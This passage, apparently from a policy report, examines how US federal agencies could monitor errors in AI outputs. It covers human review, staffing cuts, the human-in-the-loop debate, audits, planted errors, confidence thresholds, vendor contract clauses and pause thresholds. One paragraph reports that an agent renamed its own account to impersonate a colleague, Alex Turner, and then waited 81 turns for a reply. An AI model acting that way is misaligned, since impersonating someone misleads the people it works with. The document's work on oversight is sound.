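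These complaints are plausible, and many match what the auditors found. But NIST asked participants to name barriers and did not test whether removing any of them would lead to more monitoring. Some barriers may also be smaller than they seem. Rao and colleagues cite Kemell and colleagues' suggestion that useful methods may already exist in research that doesn't mention AI. GAO's discovery sampling is one example, and offices that say they are waiting for a standard could have been using it for years.

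Participants can say more reliably what stops them from measuring errors than how many errors there are. A manager knows whether she has the budget to check a sample of letters, but if she lacks it, she has little basis for estimating how many wrong letters her staff miss.

### Teams that rely on people

Outside government, too, many teams rely on people to check AI outputs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, kept the responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. They report that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but that is about 23 of the only 31 people who answered the question. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show that they relied on human evaluation more than on anything else. About 16 used another AI model as a judge, including 12 who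 also used human evaluation.

With only 31 answers, the true share could be from about 57% to 86% even if the sample were random. Pan and colleagues did not sample randomly, but recruited through events for agent builders, an online course and professional networks. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields. The survey also leaves out teams whose agents never reached a pilot.

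The interviews show why people do so much of the checking. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. A team whose agent handles insurance claims learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's care. Developers of coding agents find out sooner whether an output works, because they can run the code. Some teams had an AI judge rate its confidence in each output, sent those with low ratings to experts, and had people check a random share of the rest.

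Most teams also limited how much an agent could do alone. Of the 60 people who answered a question about this, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let agents read data but not change it. These limits reduce the harm an error can do, so they are sensible when a team can't measure errors well. But the study did not measure what share of wrong outputs the human reviewers caught.

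Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asking what their checking involved. Most had at least seven years of programming experience. Developers outside Microsoft were reluctant to discuss confidential work, so twelve of the 17 came from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers worked hard to prevent errors. They wrote standing instructions, blocked agents from deleting certain files, worked out a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterward, many read the agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed for anything odd. One developer, who had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line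 and they looked legit."

Anyone who relied on passing tests would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, but different models often make the same mistakes.

One developer still read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, partly because colleagues would ask how it worked. Others accepted less checking for prototypes, which is reasonable when an error would do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because there is too much output to read and every correction means reviewing the code again.

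These practitioners were experienced, worked at companies with generous budgets, and chose to work with agents. A claims examiner with a quota probably has less time and less understanding of how the tool fails. But an examiner who knows the benefit rules well may check a letter much more easily than a developer can check unfamiliar code.

### Fewer people to do the checking

Federal agencies have lost many of the people who could review outputs or monitor systems. The government had a net loss of nearly 265,000 workers between January 2025 and March 2026, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. It pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, and the IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*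 (2026). GAO found that the IRS had no workforce plan to identify and fill gaps in its AI skills.

Cuts can also increase the number of outputs that need checking. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* reports that the civil rights office at the Department of Health and Human Services gave "staffing shortages" as its reason for piloting ChatGPT and Copilot. The office uses ChatGPT to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid. If it is short of people who know that law, it may not notice when ChatGPT misreads a ruling.

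In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources or contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department lost 18% of its staff in the first half of 2025, and its chief information officer's office lost 23%, or 357 of 1,580 people (USDA OIG, 2025).

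Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would also require the agency to have a strong risk management framework, a well-understood network with a protected buffer zone, and continuous monitoring of its networks and tools. He said the department has the buffer zone. But the department's inspectors had found that 73 of 82 AI uses were running without an authorization, so it may be some way from meeting the other conditions.

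The conditions also address security more than accuracy. An agent with minimal privileges can't delete a database, but it can still tell a farmer that he doesn't qualify for a loan when he does. Network monitoring would show which files the agent opened, but not whether it applied the rules correctly.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, argues that the volume of work is too large to keep a human in every decision. One agency he serves regulates trucking and bus companies. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year, oversees around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent companies escape inspection. Saini suggests that AI agents could request documents from companies and take on other low-risk tasks. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said in May 2026, according to FedScoop's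 *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. He would hand over only "benign" decisions, because the government has to be able to explain what it decides.

Suppose AI agents drafted one document request for each current inspection, and an employee spent five minutes approving each request. The approvals would take about 42,000 hours a year, or the work of about 20 people. Approving a request for each of the 7 million drivers would take about 280 people. So the agency could probably have an employee approve every request if agents only sped up its current work, but not if they extended checks to everyone it now misses. Those people may remain unchecked unless the agency lets AI check them without human review.

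Whether a wrong decision is benign depends on the type of error. A company that gets an unnecessary request loses some time and can complain, but a fraudulent company that an agent wrongly passes over won't, so the agency would need to look for that error itself.

Other officials object. Melody Bell, who directs a business center at the Department of Energy, said her department would "never take the human being out of the equation." Tiffany Swygert, a technology official at the agency that runs Medicare, said her agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. Both could hold these views and still let an agent send a routine request without approval. But James Wolff, chief information officer of the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, said at an industry summit that AI would probably let his agency employ fewer people, FedScoop reported.

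Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagrees with Rojas more directly. He favors humans in the loop because he sees AI as a real security threat, and he compared using it to handing a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible. His argument is about who must answer for an error, and it doesn't establish that a reviewer with hundreds of outputs to approve would catch one.

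The case for relying on a person is stronger for some decisions, such as whether to wake state and local officials at night. Deena Disraelly, who works on emergency preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services, said that this decision still depends mainly on human judgment, according to MeriTalk's *Health Officials*. Such decisions are rare, a mistake can have serious consequences, and experienced staff can phone someone at the scene for information that the software doesn't have.

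None of these officials gave an error rate for work with or without human approval, and staff complaints don't provide one either. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees had reported incorrect information from tools that help process claims, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). Those reports are a good reason to examine the tools, but they cover only errors that employees noticed and may have corrected before a veteran's claim was affected.

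If agencies stopped requiring a person to approve every AI output, they would still need people to check the systems. Bill English, the chief AI officer in the inspector general's office at the General Services Administration, said that yearly assessments are no longer enough for systems that can change within weeks (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*). More frequent checks can still take much less time than approving everything. In the earlier example of an office that sends 10,000 letters a month, reading a random sample of 299 would take about 25 hours, compared with 833 hours for all of them. The office could then find out whether its error rate was rising, but wrong letters outside the sample would still go out.

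## Monitoring practices and the evidence for each

Agencies could start measuring wrong outputs now, but Rao and colleagues call validated methods for monitoring AI "nascent," and the evidence for proposed practices is uneven. In this table, "trial" means someone has tried the practice on AI outputs and measured the result. "Analogy" means it has worked on a similar task, such as screening luggage. "Argument" means there are reasons to expect it to help but no measurements.

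| Practice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audits of approved outputs | Errors that reviewers miss | Analogy |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows the reviewers' detection rate | Analogy |
| Review of selected outputs only | Too many outputs to read | Trial of the AI systems, with reviewers' success assumed |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Trial |
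| Automated checks | Errors that contradict the record | Trial, with mixed results |
| Scheduled retests | Unannounced changes to a model | Trial |
| Labels on AI-written records | Errors that nobody can trace to AI | Argument |
| Contract rights | Missing logs and late notice of changes | Argument |
| Thresholds for pausing | Alarms that nobody acts on | Argument |

### Blind audits of approved outputs

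In a blind audit, a computer picks approved letters at random, and an auditor from outside the reviewing team checks each one against the case file. She doesn't see the reviewer's notes, because a colleague's approval could influence her. If she finds an error, a third person confirms it. Because every approved letter is equally likely to be picked, the agency can use the results to estimate the share of wrong letters going out.

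The closest federal precedent is the food benefits program, SNAP. States review a random sample of cases each month, and federal staff recheck some of them to produce a national error rate. But the Department of Agriculture published no national rate for 2015 or 2016, after investigators found that some states had biased their reviews to lower their reported error rates. Other auditors may be tempted to bias their reviews if their bosses are judged on the results.

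If opening the file and checking a letter takes 15 minutes, auditing 300 letters takes 75 hours. The audit usually finds wrong letters after people have received them, though the office can then send corrections. It also misses good drafts that reviewers made worse, so auditors should check some of the reviewers' changes too.

### Errors planted on purpose

The Transportation Security Administration has long used planted threats to test its airport screeners. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener signals a threat, the software displays a message that the image was artificial, and she checks the bag again without it. The software also notifies her if she misses the image. It records each result, so supervisors can see what share of the projected threats screeners catch.

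An office could do the same with letters. Someone writes a letter for a closed case with one known error, such as a 30-day appeal deadline instead of 60 days, and adds it to a reviewer's queue. The mailing system must block the letter even if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of their detection rate.

The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues suggests that planting errors for reviewers to find can work in a busy service without making the targets much more common. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed may also improve their work, since feedback seemed to help participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

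Reviewers can miss errors because errors are rare. Planting more could in principle prevent this, but an office would need many. If an office handles 10,000 drafts a month and 0.2% are wrong, raising the share to 10% would take about 1,090 planted letters and 91 extra hours of reading a month. Short practice sessions might take less time. Wolfe's group found that brief search practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when they returned to images that rarely contained one.

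The main weakness is that planted errors may not be typical of the errors the AI makes. Copying real errors that auditors have found into new cases would help. Managers should also be careful with individual scores, because if ten errors are planted each month, a reviewer who catches 70% in the long run will catch five or fewer in about 15% of months.

### Sending only some outputs to people

Reviewers could spend longer on each output if they didn't have to read them all. An agency could have the AI state its confidence in each output, then send reviewers only the outputs with confidence below a threshold and accept the rest. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

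Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this approach on 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI services to companies and governments. Sixteen AI systems answered every question from the patients' records and stated their confidence. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. They calculated:

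share right = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

To qualify, a system and its reviewers together had to get at least 76% right, with enough margin for 95% confidence. Two systems with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers sent to people | 39.2% | 29.6% |
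| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Share right overall, with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest accuracy after review at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. An agency that chose between the two systems on accuracy alone could end up with a third more reviewing to do. But the size of the gap is partly due to chance. Both systems overshot the target, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparisons at a single target are noisy. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence better indicated its errors, yet Qwen needed 61.9% of its answers reviewed and MiniMax only 33.9%. This happened because Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target and overshot it by 11 points.

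A test that is too small can also make a system seem to need little human review. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its answers to people and got 76.2% right overall. It still failed, because with 375 test questions its true overall accuracy could have been as low as 72.5%.

The study's biggest limitation is that nobody reviewed the answers, so the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed answers would end up right. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the questions as on the first, more than half of the answers it marked for human review were wrong. To reach 90%, reviewers would have had to correct about four-fifths of those without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Sonnet 5 could have qualified with reviewers who corrected only about 40% of the wrong answers, which is roughly the share of silent defects that people fixed in the coding experiment. An agency should therefore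 measure its reviewers' accuracy before it relies on a threshold.

Selective review saved almost no work at higher accuracy targets. To reach 85% accuracy, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers to people. This is partly because the researchers assumed that reviewers get 90% of answers right, which keeps total accuracy from rising above 90%, and added a five-point safety margin when they chose thresholds. Still, benefits letters need to be right far more than 85% of the time.

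An agency needs cases with known answers to set the confidence threshold below which people review an output. It must also keep auditing the outputs it accepts without review, because otherwise no reviewer will see the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. An agency can also choose which outputs to review based on their consequences. For example, an office might have people read every letter that denies benefits, however confident the AI is, and only some of the letters that approve them.

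### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

To counter automation bias, an examiner can open the case file and record her own decision, the amount and the appeal deadline before she sees the AI's draft. The software locks her answers, then highlights any differences from the draft for her to resolve.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring that found people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The study of clinicians described by Columbia's biomedical informatics department found the same. These findings are some of the best evidence for any of these practices, but they concern decisions with short answers. A letter has many parts, and writing down three facts won't help the examiner notice a missing paragraph.

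The main drawback is the extra time. If the examiner has to do the whole job herself first, the AI saves her no time. Noting three facts might take two minutes, which is easier to justify for a denial than for a routine confirmation. An examiner in a hurry might also enter guesses and then accept whatever the draft contains.

The locked answers would also help an agency judge whether its officials' review is as independent as Kupor's hiring guidance requires. Officials give these answers before they see the AI's recommendation, so the agency can see how often they then change their minds.

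Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in "strategic points of friction" like this one. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue and help them maintain their skills. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on research about attention and automation rather than on trials with people who review AI outputs at work.

### Automated checks and AI judges

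Software can catch some errors without any judgment. It can compare the name, amount and deadline in a letter with the case database, look up every study in a list of references, or detect that a brief cites a page that doesn't exist. These checks cost little to run on every output, and fatigue doesn't affect them. They work only where the agency has reliable data to compare with.

A second AI model can look for less obvious errors by reading the draft alongside its sources. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that there is often evidence for a second model to find.

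In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A checker that compared the message's recipient with the instructions could have stopped the agent almost immediately.

Wang and colleagues judged that independent AI judges, together with measures such as rechecking an agent's beliefs against its surroundings, could address most of the failures. But they did not build or test such judges, and an AI model did the annotation. Every run had failed, so the study can't show how often a judge would wrongly flag good work. It does show that detection isn't enough, because an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs and no response removed the error.

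An AI judge's approval is weak evidence that an output is right, because different models often make the same mistakes. It is safer to use the judge to decide what people check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) takes this approach to correcting two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. People first check items for which the judge gave no readable verdict, then those it was unsure about, then those it rejected, and finally, if they have time, those it approved. The approved items were the most accurate, so this order finds more errors per hour than checking items at random. But any wrong outputs the judge approves go to the back of the queue, so an agency would still need to audit a random sample of approved outputs.

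The agency should test its checker as well. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that Air Force testers make an AI model fail through a simulated attack, then see whether the software monitoring it detects the failure. A benefits office could run hundreds of letters with planted errors through its checker in an afternoon, and hundreds of good ones to count false alarms. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human checking as an open question, but this test would at least show an office which errors its own software misses.

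### Rerunning the same test

To learn whether a vendor has changed a tool, an office can keep a fixed set of cases with settled answers and rerun them every month and after every announced change. It should run each case several times. If the tool gets a case wrong 5% of the time, it will get that case wrong in all three of three runs only about once in 8,000 sets of runs. If the tool used to get a case right every time and now gets it wrong three times in a row, that is therefore strong evidence of a change.

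Researchers have detected changes in hosted models, including some whose names stayed the same, by asking them the same questions repeatedly. This is evidence that retesting can reveal changes, but not that it leads offices to send out fewer wrong letters, since that also depends on what they do with the results.

A fixed set is less useful for measuring the overall error rate. With 200 cases, a tool with a 2% error rate will average four failures and one with a 4% error rate will average eight, but either could easily produce six. The office should therefore choose cases that test particular dangers, such as a claimant with two overlapping benefits, and compare results case by case.

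Someone who knows the rules must also update the cases when Congress changes a benefit, because some of the settled answers become wrong. Rao and colleagues also treat how often to monitor as an open question. Monthly retests are a reasonable start for a tool that writes thousands of letters a month, especially if software can compare most of the answers.

### Labels on AI-written records

An office can save the AI's draft with the final letter and record the model's version, the date and the reviewer. If a claimant later complains about a wrong deadline, an investigator can see whether the AI or an employee introduced it, then find every other letter that the same version drafted. The incident form also needs a question about AI use, such as whether an AI tool helped to produce the record, with "don't know" as a possible answer. VA's plan to add an AI category to its reporting system would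 cover the incident form but not the saved drafts.

Labels also let the office compare reported error rates for AI-drafted letters and others. If staff report 12 errors in 60,000 AI-drafted letters and three in 40,000 others, the rates are 2 and 0.75 per 10,000. That difference is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the AI is worse, because the office may give it harder cases or staff may be more suspicious of its letters.

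The case for labels is that without them, inspectors at VA could learn almost nothing about how often AI caused harm. Nobody there has yet measured how much labels would have helped.

Labeling takes little effort when the drafting tool does it automatically. It is much less reliable when a doctor copies text from a general-purpose chat tool, because she has to remember to label it. If employees expect punishment for using AI, some will leave the label off. An agency that stores drafts must also protect more private information. Federal records rules sometimes let staff destroy drafts, so the agency must decide to keep them.

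### What agencies can demand from vendors

Agencies can't label a model's version or retest after a change if the vendor doesn't tell them about the change. On September 28, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause that partly addresses this. GSA has had to include the clause in new solicitations for large language model systems since October 19. For existing contracts, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets the contracting officer decide whether to add it, but the officer must offer the vendor "appropriate consideration," meaning something in return.

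The clause requires vendors to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability," according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a system reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the vendor must give the agency a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that other software can read. An investigator might learn from these records that a tool opened a claimant's 2025 file instead of the 2026 one, but not necessarily why, because the vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

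Vendors must also give notice within seven calendar days when a material change significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces the truthfulness of outputs or the model's performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Agencies still need to run their own retests, because an office that sends 10,000 letters a month would send about 2,300 before the notice was due. A vendor that believes an update is an improvement would also have no reason to report it, even if it broke one agency's instructions.

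The company that signs the contract may not know about a change either. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors who build on someone else's model are responsible for meeting the requirements but may depend on the model's provider for the information they need to do so. The clause requires them to pass relevant requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data.

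The clause's definition of the government's data outputs excludes metadata and logs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency that wants to keep full logs should therefore ask for them separately. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents applies to threats to the security of government data, so a letter with the wrong appeal deadline would probably not count.

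The clause also covers only language models. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general, which would have included a model that scores tax returns or predicts sepsis. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), that draft also addressed simultaneous access to old and new models. Such access would let an agency run its test cases on both versions before switching, so agencies should try to get it in their contracts.

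The government may run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, safety, bias and "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could interpret that last phrase very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). An agency could then penalize vendors for political reasons, using assessments meant to find errors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. The clause has been mandatory for less than two months, so it is too early to know whether vendors give useful notice or agencies use the logs.

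### A named person who must stop the tool

Someone must be able to act on what these checks find, and Gaube and colleagues argue that organizations should assign that job explicitly. A reviewer who can correct a letter usually can't suspend the tool that keeps making the same mistake.

Before launch, the agency should write down how many errors trigger a pause, who must order it and how quickly, what staff will do without the tool, and what must happen before the tool returns. Setting the number early is meant to keep a manager who depends on the tool from deciding, after seeing the results, that they aren't so bad. The contract clause helps because under it the government may suspend use of a model at any time.

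The case for preset thresholds still rests on argument alone. Michigan's hospitals paused their sepsis alerts after nurses complained, so organizations do sometimes stop a tool, but that doesn't establish that a preset threshold would have worked better. A threshold can also cause needless pauses when a sample is bad only by chance.

The hardest part may be getting letters drafted during the pause. If drafting a letter by hand takes 20 minutes, 10,000 letters would take about 3,300 hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 20 people. The office may no longer employ those people, and a manager without them has a strong reason to ignore an alarm. Pausing the model for one type of letter, or returning to an older version of it, is more realistic than stopping everything.

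### A monitoring plan for benefits letters

The office in the earlier calculations uses AI to draft 10,000 letters a month. A serious error is a wrong decision, amount or deadline, or a missing explanation of appeal rights. The office's six reviewers catch 70% of these, and about 60 letters with serious errors (0.6%) still go out each month. A real office would replace these invented figures with its own after a few months of measurement.

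| Check | Monthly volume | Added hours | Alarm | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares letters with the case database | 10,000 drafts | 10 | Twice the usual number of mismatches | Tool manager |
| Reviewer records key facts before seeing the draft | 2,000 letters that deny, cut or end benefits | 67 | Twice the usual number of disagreements | Review supervisor |
| Planted errors | 60, or ten per reviewer | 20 | Reviewers catch fewer than 33 | Review supervisor |
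| Blind audit | 300 approved letters, plus 20 with known errors | 85 | Four errors in approved letters: investigate; six: pause | Quality lead investigates; program director pauses |
| Fixed test | 200 cases, three runs each | 20 | Three cases that always passed now fail every run | Tool manager |
| Incident reports on labeled letters | About 30 | 15 | Two reports of the same error | Quality lead |

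The quality lead spends another 20 hours a month compiling the results. This brings the total to 237 hours a month, enough work for roughly one and a half people, and adds about 28% to the 833 hours of review. The quality lead reports to the agency's Chief AI Officer instead of the program director, so that nobody who depends on the tool controls the audit.

The alarm goes off when reviewers catch fewer than 33 of the 60 errors planted that month. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, this will happen in less than 1% of months. If they catch only 50%, it will happen in about three months out of four. After an alarm, the supervisor would look for a cause, such as a backlog that leaves reviewers too little time, and slow the flow of letters until the detection rate recovers.

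In a normal month, the auditors find about two errors. By chance, they would find four or more about once every nine months and six or more about once every eight years. If the share of wrong letters rose from 0.6% to 2%, they would find at least four errors in 85% of months and at least six in 55%. A rise to 1% would set off the lower alarm, at four errors, in only about one month in three, so the office should also plot the weekly counts on a drift chart. These figures assume that the auditors notice every error, which the office can check with the 20 letters that have known errors. If the auditors catch only 16 of those, the office should divide the number of errors found in the other letters by 0.8 to estimate the true number.

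Suppose that by the third week of May the auditors have found six wrong letters, four of them overpayment notices with the wrong deadline. The quality lead calls the program director, who must suspend the tool for overpayment notices within one working day. She doesn't have to wait for proof of the cause. If she refuses to suspend it, she must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. The office sends about 500 of these notices a month, and it can cover the 167 hours needed to draft them by hand with overtime.

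Meanwhile, the tool manager reruns the fixed test and asks the vendor whether the model has changed. Every letter is labeled, so staff can find all the overpayment notices drafted since the last good audit, check their deadlines with software and send corrections that give recipients a new period to appeal. Before the office uses the tool for these notices again, the tool must draft notices for 300 past cases with no wrong deadlines. That would give the office 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of notices would have the fault.

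The office could offset the time all this takes by reading only half of the 8,000 letters that don't deny, cut or end benefits, which would save 333 hours a month. If those letters have the usual error rate, about 56 more wrong ones would go out, nearly doubling the total. If the software check had already removed three-quarters of the errors, the increase would be about 14. The office should keep reading every letter until it knows from its own audits which estimate is closer.
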